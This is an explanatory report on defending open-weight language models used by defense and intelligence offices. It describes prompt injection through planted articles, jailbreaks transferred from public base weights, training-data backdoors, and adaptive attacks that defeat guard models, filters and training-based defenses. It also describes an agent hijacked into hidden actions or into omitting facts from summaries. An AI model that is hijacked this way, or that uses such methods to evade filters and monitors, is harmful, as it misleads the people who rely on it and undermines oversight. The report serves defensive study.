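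Limits on access to documents work best when the software that searches the database enforces them. Suppose an analyst is cleared to read reports on a port but not the names of the agents who wrote them. A model that is given the names and told to keep them secret may still reveal them in response to a clever question. It can't reveal them if the software checks the analyst's clearance first and never retrieves the names.

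Fine-tuning breaks this arrangement. Once a contractor has trained a model on a thousand classified reports, the weights reflect their contents, and no setting can hide a particular report from a particular user. Models can repeat passages from their training data, so the safest rule is to limit the fine-tuned model to people who were allowed to read every report it was trained on. The alternative is to keep the most sensitive reports out of training and supply them through document search, which checks clearances.

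The fine-tuned weights are therefore worth keeping secret. A thief who copied them would move from grey-box to white-box access and could prepare attacks on the exact model in use. Because the base weights θ are public, the thief could also subtract them from the stolen weights to isolate Δ, everything the deployer had changed. If the base model were closed, the thief would have to steal its weights too to make that comparison.

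The secret part may also be very small. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. In the earlier LoRA example, the correction had 0.32% as many numbers as the table it modified. At that ratio, a correction for the whole model would take up about 51 megabytes, and anyone who stole it could download the rest of the model.

Technicians often have wider access than the analysts they support. Jack Teixeira, who posted classified documents online in 2022 and 2023, maintained computer systems for an Air National Guard intelligence unit. A deployer could require two people to approve any copy of the derivative and could encrypt it when it isn't running. But a running model needs its weights in memory, so disk encryption doesn't protect them from the machine's administrators.

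### Palantir's air-gapped Nemotron models

A partnership between Palantir and the chipmaker NVIDIA combines all these measures in one product. Most of the available detail comes from NVIDIA's sales announcement, *Open Models, Closed Environments*. According to the announcement, Palantir will adapt NVIDIA's Nemotron open models for US government agencies and run them in air-gapped environments. The agencies can train the models on their own data and will own the resulting weights.

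Palantir's software controls which data the models may use. NVIDIA advertises "explicit data authorization, architecturally enforced isolation and full auditability", and concludes that running on air-gapped machines keeps data and models secure. NVIDIA doesn't report any attempt to attack the system or name an agency that uses it. The design described is sensible, but a buyer would have to test whether the software enforces the permissions.

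NVIDIA also says that the agencies' weights will "encode their operational knowledge", which it presents as an advantage. This does benefit the owner, but an adversary who steals a copy could also learn something about how the agency works.

The most questionable feature is continual improvement, NVIDIA's promise that agencies can keep training their models on new data and users' feedback. If some of that data comes from imported documents, a foreign government could influence the model's weights. Hidden instructions in a prompt normally affect a model only while they are in its context, but poisoned examples in a training set can leave a lasting backdoor. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning results suggest that a large volume of clean feedback wouldn't necessarily weaken the effect of the poisoned examples.

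An agency could prevent much of this by quarantining new examples until people approve them and keeping the previous version of the weights so that it can revert to it. NVIDIA's announcement doesn't describe such a process. Auditability would help after an incident if the agency could trace each version of the weights to the records used to train it.

Nemotron has one advantage over Llama because NVIDIA publishes much of its training data as well as its weights. An agency can search that data for suspicious documents, though finding 250 of them among trillions of tokens would be hard without knowing the trigger. If someone later discovered a trigger, the agency could look for it in the published data and in the documents it had imported.

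### Government guidance and the secrecy of weights

The US National Security Agency (NSA), the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and their allied counterparts published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* in April 2024. They recommend using hashes and signatures to check a model's origin and integrity, and inspecting imported models in a separate development area before deploying them. Both recommendations apply to Llama as it stands.

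The same agencies tell deployers to protect the weights from theft. They suggest hardening the interfaces that give access to the weights, storing them in a tightly restricted zone and using special hardware where feasible. This advice applies fully to a fine-tuned derivative whose weights have not been released, but only partly to a public base model such as Llama 3, because an adversary can download its weights.

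NIST's 2024 guidance on secure development of generative AI is easier to adapt. It asks organizations to protect weights from both unauthorized access and modification. An office using a public base model such as Llama only needs to protect its copy from modification, because adversaries can already read the same weights. Its derivative of that model needs both protections.

In May 2025, the NSA, CISA and several allies recommended that developers of foundation models give assurances about the sources of their training data and certify that it contained no known compromised material. Such a certificate has some value, mainly because it makes somebody responsible. It can't cover poisoned data that the developer never noticed, and someone who downloads a free model has little power to demand a certificate.

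The defense authorization act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop security requirements for the AI it buys, covering poisoned data, tampering, insiders and theft. Model weights are among the things to be protected, and contractors will need to know whether that means the weights of the public base model, those of the derivative built from it, or both. If the Pentagon treated them alike, a company could spend heavily to protect a base model that anyone can download from Hugging Face.

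Even if the derivative model is never stolen, an adversary can practice attacks on the public base model. Whether those attacks work against the derivative depends on how it and its filters respond.

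## Do private fine-tuning, filters and attack-resistant training work when the base is public?

Once the journal's article reaches the summarizer, the office depends on its contractor's protections. The contractor may have fine-tuned the weights, trained the model to resist hidden instructions, or added filters to check its input and output. Some of these protections rely on a secret, while others are supposed to hold even against someone who knows exactly how they work.

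### Private fine-tuning

Fine-tuning makes the deployed weights differ from the public ones, but only as a side effect. FitzGerald and colleagues describe their goal for EdgeRunner 20B as "knowledge injection", and Scale AI wanted Defense Llama to answer military questions. Neither developer presents its training as protection against attacks prepared on the base model.

Developers often want a modified model to stay close to the original. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) describes editing EdgeRunner 20B's weights to suppress its refusals, and reports how far the edit shifted the model's answer probabilities on non-military prompts. A small shift is good for the contractor because the model has kept its other abilities, but it also helps an adversary because the edited model still responds to most inputs much as the original did.

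Keeping a derivative's weights secret does not protect it much by itself. In tests by Tan and colleagues, jailbreaks prepared on the public base worked on most derivatives. They also tried adding other protections, with these results for derivatives of Llama 3 8B.

| Added protection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Filter for odd-looking text | 75.8% |
| Safety reminders or examples in the prompt | 73.6–74.0% |
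| Extra training on refusals | 60.6–68.0% |
| "Circuit breakers", which disrupt internal activity linked to harmful answers | 61.6% |
| A secret change to the base before fine-tuning | 28.0% |

The secret change is Tan and colleagues' own invention, and the only protection in the table designed for a deployer whose base model is public. Before fine-tuning, the deployer uses a secret key to rewrite the public weights in a way that leaves every answer the same. Part of the rewriting shuffles the model's internal units. Many blocks in a language model compute

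W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where σ acts on each number separately. If P is a shuffle, the deployer replaces W₁ with PW₁, b₁ with Pb₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ. The last replacement undoes the shuffle, so the output does not change. Elsewhere in the model, the deployer multiplies some weights by secret factors and divides their partners by the same factors.

After fine-tuning from the rewritten weights, success rates fell from 67–89% to 18–31% across four base models, with no noticeable loss on ordinary tasks.

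It isn't obvious why this works. Right after the rewriting, the model gives the same answers as the public base, so it must have the same weaknesses, and the protection must come from the fine-tuning that follows. Shuffling alone should not affect fine-tuning, since ordinary training treats the units alike whatever their order. The multiplications are the likelier cause because they change how the weights respond to training. A deployer would want to confirm the cause, because a protection that depends on the details of training could disappear when a contractor changes its training method.

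The key and the derivative both have to stay secret. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with the protected weights could work out an approximate key. When they guessed keys at random, the best of ten guesses gave an average attack success rate of 29.9% across three base models. Each guess took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, so a state could try thousands. All these figures are for jailbreaks, and the defense might do better or worse against instructions hidden in an article.

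### Teaching a model to ignore instructions in its data

StruQ and its successor SecAlign train a model to follow instructions in the user's request and ignore any hidden in outside material. The software around the model separates the two with reserved markers and deletes any copies of those markers from the outside material, so that an attacker cannot fake the boundary.

StruQ's training data includes examples with an instruction planted in the outside material and a correct answer that ignores it. SecAlign adds a wrong answer for comparison. In one example from later work on the method, a user asks for a program to find all the prime numbers in a range. The outside material contains the range, 4 to 20, followed by an instruction to write an anagram of "fire". The correct answer is the program, and the wrong answer is "rife".

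SecAlign uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the weights to minimize

−log σ(β[log(p(good) / p₀(good)) − log(p(bad) / p₀(bad))])

Here *p* is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and *p*₀ is the same probability for the original, undefended model. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly the training keeps the model close to the original. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more likely than it was before training and the bad answer becomes less likely.

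Attack-resistant training does not require secrecy. The methods are public, and Meta has released Llama 3 models trained with them. SecAlign reports near-zero success rates even for attacks that used the model's weights.

That result lasted until July 2025, when *May I have your Attention?*, by Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, reported attack success rates of up to 70% against StruQ and SecAlign when the attacker had the exact weights. The paper's full results go higher. The table shows how often an older standard attack and the paper's new one made SecAlign-defended models begin an answer with "Hacked".

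| Tokens added by the attacker | Llama 3 8B, standard attack | Llama 3 8B, new attack | Mistral 7B, standard attack | Mistral 7B, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 30 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 35 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

Each figure comes from only 40 examples, so chance alone could move it by about 15 percentage points. Still, 15 extra tokens raised the standard attack's success rate on Llama 3 from 12.5% to 45%. SecAlign's near-zero score had depended partly on a length limit that the testers chose and a real attacker could ignore. StruQ did worse, with the two attacks together succeeding on 31 of 40 examples for its Llama 3 model and 38 of 40 for its Mistral model.

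Pandya and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the exact weights and the whole input, including the user's request. An adversary facing a privately fine-tuned summarizer knows neither. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) also gave their attacker snapshots of the weights saved during the defensive training. Attack success rates rose from near zero to as high as 96% against SecAlign and 100% against StruQ.

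Real attackers don't have those snapshots, but Yang and colleagues found that someone with both the base weights and the final defended weights could approximate them. If a contractor deploys Meta's published defended model unchanged, an adversary has both sets of weights this attack needs. Doing the defensive training privately keeps the final weights from the adversary, although some attack texts prepared on one defended model also worked on another.

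### Twelve defenses against attackers who adapt

SecAlign was not an unusual case. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations, tested 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. Many had tested against a fixed list of known attack texts, or had run a standard attack without adjusting it to the defense. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense, used far more computing power, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

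| Type of defense | Defenses tested | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta-SecAlign | 96–100% |
| Guard models | Protect AI, Prompt Guard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Guard model | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | MELON | 76–95% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

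The change was largest for Meta-SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign. A fixed set of attacks on AI agents succeeded against it 2% of the time, while the adapted attack succeeded 96% of the time. The rates in the table can't be used to rank the defenses, because Nasr and colleagues used different tests for different defenses.

Tests of MELON, a defense for AI agents, give a rough idea of how much secrecy helps. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless task that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON treats the action as a response to instructions in the outside material. Attackers who knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and those who knew its full design succeeded 95% of the time. Keeping the design secret therefore stopped only about a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise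 have worked.

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks and defenses, their automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The participants' figure counts a case as a success if any one of them succeeded, so it is weak evidence of what a lone attacker could do. But a state can also assign many people to one target.

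Most of these attackers could try a text, see the result and revise the text. An adversary targeting an air-gapped summarizer would have to do this on its own copies of the base model and any published defense.

### What SecPO improves

According to Nasr and colleagues, the only training that made image classifiers meaningfully robust used new attacks, optimized against the model as it learned. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, October 2026) applied this idea to prompt injection. For each training example, another AI model made 240 attempts to find a strong hidden instruction to use against the current version of the model being trained. The researchers then trained on the best one.

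SecPO also changes SecAlign's formula, DPO. DPO keeps the new model close to the undefended one, even on inputs that contain a hidden instruction, where the undefended model behaves badly. SecPO instead takes *p*₀ from the undefended model's response to the same input with the hidden instruction removed. Training then pulls the model toward what it would have said without the hidden instruction.

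Three black-box attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct succeeded 89.6% of the time on average when the model was trained with Meta-SecAlign's method, and 10.5% of the time with the new method. The model's scores on ordinary tasks held steady. Against one of the attacks, the stronger training examples cut the success rate from 89.1% to 29.2%, and the new formula cut it further to 12.3%.

Chen and colleagues also tried two white-box attacks on the defended Llama model, which succeeded 5.8% and 10.6% of the time. Neither was Pandya and colleagues' new attack, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 70% from July 2025. The 5.8% comes from the older standard attack and is more comparable with that attack's 12.5–45% success rate against SecAlign on Llama 3 8B, although the base models and tests still differ. SecPO is probably an improvement, but the 5.8% doesn't show how it would do against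 the stronger attack. On the other white-box test, the new formula did slightly worse than DPO trained with the same strong examples, with attacks succeeding 10.6% of the time against 9.7%.

Filters probably can't easily catch white-box attacks when the base model is public. Tan and colleagues prepared their jailbreaks using the base's internal calculations, and a filter for odd-looking text stopped none of them. This casts doubt on Chen and colleagues' decision to exclude white-box attacks from their threat model on the grounds that such attacks produce unreadable text that a filter can easily catch.

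SecPO's results on agents are more encouraging. With up to 800 attempts per case, attackers hijacked a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model defended with SecPO in 8.8% of 80 cases, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign and 11.3% for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5. Another test, of 481 cases, resembles the misleading digest problem because the hidden instruction was on the same subject as the user's request. In one case, the user wanted a medical diagnosis and the hidden text was an instruction to give a plausible but wrong one. These attacks succeeded 12.3% of the time against SecPO and 55.1% against Meta-SecAlign.

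The attacks that still worked often presented an unauthorized action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of 140 successful attacks in one set of tests, the model also completed that task, so the user might not have noticed the attack. The average cost of a successful attack on the Qwen model rose from $5.92 with Meta-SecAlign to $34.90 with SecPO, which is still too little to deter a government.

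An intelligence office should also check what attack-resistant training makes a model leave out. SecPO trains a model to ignore planted instructions, but a sentence worded as an order may be the information the office needs, such as a harbor notice telling all ships to leave by Friday. A summarizer needs to report such text without obeying it. Chen and colleagues distinguish this from ignoring the text, and they trained the model to ignore it.

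The defended weights are also public, so an office that ran them unchanged would get a more resistant model, but the adversary would have white-box access to it.

### Why a low attack rate is no guarantee

Testers can show that an attack works, but they can't rule out all attacks because there are too many possible texts to try. The measured success rate is therefore a minimum, which a better attacker may exceed, as happened with SecAlign. Chen and colleagues warn that stronger attacks may defeat their model too.

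Even an accurate failure rate doesn't predict how often a model will fail when an adversary chooses the inputs. If a pump fails on 5.8% of days, its owner can plan for three or four failures every two months. An adversary with a model's exact weights can look for failures in advance. If it drafts 40 articles, each with an independent 5.8% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.942^40, or about 91%, and it can publish only that one. An adversary with only the base weights can't be sure which draft will work on the derivative, and that uncertainty is probably the main benefit of keeping the derivative secret.

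### Guard models with public weights

Meta publishes several tools for screening a model's inputs and outputs. Llama Guard is a Llama model fine-tuned to label a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe and to name the kind of harm. Prompt Guard is a much smaller classifier for jailbreaks and injected instructions. LlamaFirewall combines Prompt Guard with a scanner for insecure code and a model that checks an agent's reasoning for signs of hijacking.

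Llama Guard is a poor fit for the intelligence office because it screens for harmful content. It might block the answers about weapons that Scale AI built Defense Llama to give, and it would not flag a digest that leaves out a warship. Prompt Guard is closer to what the office needs, since it could screen each article before the summarizer processes it.

But the adversary can also download Prompt Guard and discard every attack draft that its copy flags. Nasr and colleagues simulated this by giving their attacker the guard's verdicts and confidence scores. Google's Model Armor did no better than Prompt Guard under these conditions, even though its weights are not public.

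An adversary can't observe a guard model running in an air-gapped office, so one that nobody outside has run should be harder to evade than these tests suggest. A contractor could make such a guard by retraining a published one on its own examples. But the result would be a private derivative of a public base, and attacks that work on the published guard might carry over to it, as they do between summarizers.

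A stricter guard raises more false alarms. One text that got past a detector read like a routine company policy on record-keeping, and a guard strict enough to catch it would also flag many innocent documents. An office with twenty articles a day can tolerate this better than a public chatbot can, because if the guard wrongly flags 5% of articles, a person has to read only about one extra article a day. But participants in Nasr and colleagues' contest still produced 123 successful injections against the strictest setting. The researchers still consider guard models useful against unsophisticated attackers, but a foreign intelligence service is a sophisticated one.

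### Output filters

An output filter checks the model's answer before the user sees it. The simplest kind is ordinary code with a list of forbidden strings. The code makes its decision without using the model, so an attacker can't get a forbidden string past it by manipulating the model, and can't find the list in the model's weights.

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested such a filter in April 2026 for their paper *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells AI security testing. They put three secrets, including a password-like token, in a chatbot's system prompt. An attacking model then tried to extract the secrets, making ten attempts per round and learning from the replies.

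Each defense that relied on a model eventually failed when used alone. An input screen that combined fixed rules with a guard model broke first, in round 39. Instructions never to reveal credentials lasted until round 49, and the most durable defense, which repeated the security rules at the start and end of the prompt, until round 277. None of them had fully broken in an initial 25-round test, so a shorter evaluation would have made them all look fairly good. The output filter leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, whether alone or combined with the other defenses. (The count may be too low, since six runs of 5,000 attacks each would make 30,000.)

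The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. The filter blocked answers containing exact pieces of the system prompt, and Deep and colleagues counted a leak only when they found an exact match, so the scoring would have missed almost anything the filter missed. They acknowledge that an encoded or reworded secret could get past both.

The model-based defenses also worked better together than the headline result implies. With all of them combined and the output filter removed, 23 of 5,000 attacks caused a leak. The worst leak scored 0.10 on a scale where a single secret counts for 0.30, so no attack extracted any of the three secrets word for word.

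For the intelligence office, a filter like this could stop the summarizer from showing an agent's name to an analyst who isn't cleared to see it, because the office can list the names in advance. The filter would miss a subtly wrong summary, which contains no forbidden string. The office could have the software flag any digest that fails to mention a ship named in the original articles, but a one-page digest of twenty articles has to leave out most of what they contain. The software would flag the digest nearly every morning, and the analysts would soon ignore the warnings.

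## What limits the damage when the model is fooled?

A deployer can also plan for the attacks that succeed. Under least privilege, an old rule in computer security, each program gets only the access its job requires. The intelligence office's summarizer has to read twenty articles and write one page, so it doesn't need to send email, delete files or open the personnel database. If the surrounding software gives it no way to do these things, even an attacker who takes complete control of the model through an article can't make it do them. Holding the weights doesn't help the adversary get around these limits, because ordinary code outside the model enforces them.

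In May 2026, the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies published joint advice on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). In one of their examples, hidden instructions in a phishing email get an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The agencies want strict limits on what agents can access, and would ideally use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, according to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*. TechInformed reports that the advice is aimed partly at the defense sector, where a lot of the work is high-risk and sensitive.

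Testers can check permission limits without finding a way to fool the model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) inserted the malicious action directly, as if the adversary already controlled the model, to see whether software outside the model would block it. In a separate test of ordinary work, the limits reduced the share of tasks completed by 8.6 percentage points.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, is a simple way to apply least privilege to an agent's design. Meta calls prompt injection an unsolved weakness of all language models. Until that changes, it recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in a single session:

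- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs to read untrusted input, access private data, and communicate with outsiders should not act without a person's approval or some other reliable check. Meta's example is an email assistant that receives spam with instructions to forward the user's inbox to an attacker. The attack fails if the assistant reads only trusted senders' mail, has no private data to leak, or needs the user's approval to write to strangers.

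An air-gapped summarizer that reads foreign articles alongside secret reports has the first two properties but not the third, so it satisfies the rule. The foreign government's article could still work, because it only has to distort the digest. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's response, which it classes as a lower-consequence outcome. For an intelligence office, that could be the most serious outcome, though Meta's classification may be fair for a shopping assistant.

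### Keeping outside text away from the plan

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) lets an agent handle untrusted text and still take actions. It builds on a proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to split the work between two models. Suppose an officer asks an agent to summarize the day's articles and email the summary to the duty desk.

1. A planning model, which sees the request but not the articles, writes a short program: fetch the articles, summarize them, send the summary to the duty desk.
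2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the articles and writes the summary.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and passes the summary along without showing it to the planning model.

If an article contains an instruction to copy the email to an outsider, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't send anything. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the interpreter also records where each piece of data came from and who may read it. It checks these labels against the deployer's policies before each action. A policy could, for example, block any email to an address that came from an article.

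Even an adversary who has the weights of both models and writes text that works perfectly on the quarantined one can't add a step to the program. The adversary can still distort the summary and influence any choice the program already contains. For example, if the program alerts the fleet when an article reports a departure, a false report will trigger the alert. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes attacks on agents that operate a computer through its screen, in which fake cookie banners and altered pixels got past additional checks on the data.

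CaMeL is less flexible than an ordinary agent because its planning model has to write the whole program before the system opens any documents, so it can't change the plan in response to what they contain. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an ordinary agent, but later tests found that it was substantially worse.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested CaMeL on teams of agents doing multi-step professional tasks. With no security policies switched on, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. With policies on, it completed only 18 of 48 tasks in tests for *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026). In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed 29 of 97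 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59 but let a few attacks through.

Developers of rival designs ran the last two comparisons, so they had a reason to show CaMeL at a disadvantage. Peters-Gill and colleagues were extending CaMeL, so their figures are harder to dismiss. The loss is smaller with stronger models, which suggests it will shrink as models improve, although a deployer restricted to open weights may have to wait longer.

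In a separate set of attack tests, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL cut the average success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Two older models accounted for most of that improvement, and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. In the attacks that still worked, one agent copied text from an outside source into its instructions to another agent, which then trusted that text. No attacks succeeded when the researchers also kept instructions and data separate between agents, so a contractor that connects several CaMeL agents has to do the same.

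### A misled reader or a hijacked agent

An agent's orders and file changes are separate events, so software can hold each one until it passes a check. Some can also be undone, as when an office restores a deleted file from a backup, but an order can't be undone once a ship's crew has carried it out. A sensible deployer would therefore let the agent draft orders freely but not send them.

A summarizer does harm when someone believes a misleading summary, and no permission setting prevents that. The reader may also be the person who gives the orders. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes a system whose output goes to commanders. Even a version that couldn't fire anything could do great damage by omitting that a building is a school.

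For an agent, then, limits in the software can prevent much of the worst damage. A summarizer depends much more on its readers.

### What US policy requires of human reviewers

The Pentagon's main rule on human control, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), is about weapons. It requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that the people in charge of them keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a government white paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, with no fixed level that suits every case.

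The directive excludes cyber capabilities and systems that aren't weapons, so it doesn't require anyone to check the summarizer's digest and probably doesn't cover an agent that edits a supply database. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision that Senator Mark Kelly added to the annual defense bill in June 2026 to keep humans in authority over lethal force. But a misleading digest may do its damage long before anyone considers using force.

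Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports broader advice from the Five Eyes agencies, which want a human to approve any high-impact action an agent takes. But this is only guidance, and it depends on the approver noticing when something is wrong.

### How often people catch a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for it with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

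People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people more trusting of its advice. Some participants changed a wrong answer to a right one, so these percentages aren't error rates.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice against a picture guide. When the AI was wrong in those rounds, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, and the comparison group did so 18.2% of the time.

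The true problem is probably larger, because the number of rounds analyzed suggests that they include some in which the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI and so could not switch to its answer. If participants' first answers were as accurate as in their practice rounds, the cadets gave up about 10% of their correct answers when the AI disagreed, and the public about 35%. This correction is rough because the practice rounds had no time limit.

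An analyst reading a digest is in a worse position than the cadets were, because the cadets committed to an answer before they saw the advice and the analyst starts with the digest. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. A digest that left out a warship would cause that kind of error. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying quality, so analysts whose summarizer has been right every morning for six months have probably stopped checking it.

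Teaching users to distrust the model has risks too. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew in 1988 rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Too much trust contributed to two Patriot missile accidents in 2003, which killed three people by Horowitz and Kahn's count. The Patriot's automated system had made an error, and its operators usually left it on its automatic settings.

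Reviewers may also have very little time. Critics at a September 2026 hearing in Washington warned that military targeting with AI may move faster than people can authenticate the results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Independent sources, logs and a fallback

A reviewer who reads only the digest will almost certainly not notice that something is missing. Reading all twenty articles would catch the omission but make the summarizer pointless.

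The office could compromise by having an analyst read two articles, chosen at random, before opening the digest. On any morning, the analyst has a 10% chance of picking the newspaper report about the warship. If the adversary suppresses one report every day for a month, the chance of picking at least one is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. Random checks are therefore much better at exposing a long campaign than at stopping a single well-timed deception.

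A source that the adversary can't write to is better still. A satellite picture of the harbor will show an empty berth regardless of what the shipping journal has published. A second summarizer built on an unrelated base model is a weaker check, because some attacks work across model families. But it costs little to run, and analysts can investigate the points where the two digests disagree.

Logs help after the office discovers a bad article. If the software has kept every input, every digest and the model version that produced it, the office can find earlier digests that the same journal may have distorted. The *Agentic AI addendum introduction* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency also asks for logs of an agent's reasoning so that people can review it. A fooled model may give a sensible explanation for leaving out the warship, so these logs are less reliable here than the record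 of inputs and digests, which doesn't depend on the model explaining itself accurately.

The office also needs a way to work while the model is switched off. People can read twenty articles a day themselves, but other units would find it harder to return to manual work. Kahn and colleagues report that Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, let 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps match the performance of a cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. If that unit lost confidence in its software during a battle, it would struggle to find enough people to do the work by hand.

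### Adding up the layers

Some invented numbers show how these protections combine. Suppose a planted article fools the model 60% of the time, a filter misses 20% of such articles, and a human reviewer misses 10% of the distorted digests. If the layers fail independently, the share of articles that succeed is

0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.012, or 1.2%

Now suppose the filter's weights are public and the adversary publishes only articles that its own copy of the filter lets through. The filter then stops none of them, and the share rises to 0.6 × 0.1, or 6%.

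| Invented example | Ordinary planted article | Article prepared on the filter's public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the filter | 20% | 100% |
| Also fools the model | 12% | 60% |
| Also gets past the reviewer | 1.2% | 6% |
| At least one success in 100 independent attempts | 70% | 99.8% |
| A success before the first detection | 1.3% | 10% |

The fourth row is calculated as 1 − 0.988^100 and 1 − 0.94^100. Three layers of protection look nearly useless against a patient adversary in this row only because the calculation assumes that the office learns nothing from the attacks it catches.

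The last row assumes that the office stops the campaign the first time the filter flags an article or the reviewer spots a distorted digest. With the public filter, each attempt has a 6% chance of succeeding and a 54% chance that the reviewer catches it. In the remaining 40% of cases, the model isn't fooled and nobody notices the attempt. The adversary's chance of succeeding before it is caught is therefore 6/(6 + 54), or 10%. In practice, the adversary could start again with another journal, and the office might dismiss the first warning as a false alarm. Still, in this example, responding to a detected attack helps the office more than modestly improving any single layer would.

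The weakest assumption in the calculation is that the three failures are independent. Multiplying their rates is correct only if an article that fools the model is no more likely than other attacks to get past the filter and the reviewer. But an article in smooth, ordinary prose may be more likely to get past all three. If every article the reviewer missed had also fooled the model and passed the filter, as many as 10% of articles could succeed with the same individual rates, more than eight times the original estimate.

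The 100 attempts are also unlikely to be independent, which helps the office. If all the articles use the same trick, they may all fail for the same reason. In the extreme case where they all succeed or fail together, the chance of any success stays at 1.2% or 6% no matter how many articles the adversary publishes. An adversary with a copy of the model can avoid this by preparing several tricks.

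The reviewer's 10% figure is also optimistic for an attack that removes information. If the reviewer sees only the digest and misses every omission, 12% of ordinary planted articles succeed, and so do 60% of those prepared using the filter.

### What defense deployers disclose

NVIDIA's announcement of its Nemotron models with Palantir covers more of these limits than most, but it doesn't specify which actions the models can take or which of them need a person's approval.

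Public accounts of Defense Llama cover its training, its intended uses and the kind of network it runs on, but not what its output can trigger. This gap is significant because the intended uses include command and control, which could mean anything from drafting a memo to passing on an order. Lockheed Martin discloses that LMText Navigator runs on the company's premises, which limits where the data goes but not what the tool can do. EdgeRunner AI's paper covers a model and its test scores, so whoever deploys the model would set its permissions.

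*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon approved ChatGPT, a closed product, for unclassified work only, after months of security testing.

Deployers have good reasons to keep exact permissions and network details secret, but a contractor could state publicly that its model can't send a message or change a file without a person's approval. An adversary would learn little it could use, because the software enforces the limit whether or not the adversary knows about it.

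## Would a closed model be safer, and why do defense users still choose open ones?

If the intelligence office's summarizer ran on a closed model, the foreign government behind the shipping journal would have no copy to practice attacks on, which is a real advantage for the office. But attackers regularly fool closed models without their weights, and the office would have to accept a provider's control over the model.

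### What secret weights make harder

The adversary could still open an account with the provider and practice on the version sold to the public. But the provider can see what customers submit and might notice one who sends hundreds of versions of the same article about a port, each with a different hidden instruction. A careful adversary would spread the work over many accounts. Secret weights therefore make practice slower and riskier but don't prevent it.

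Some closed models have no public version. Breaking Defense noted in May 2026 that the US National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model, which was not yet publicly available. An adversary without special access could not have practiced on it.

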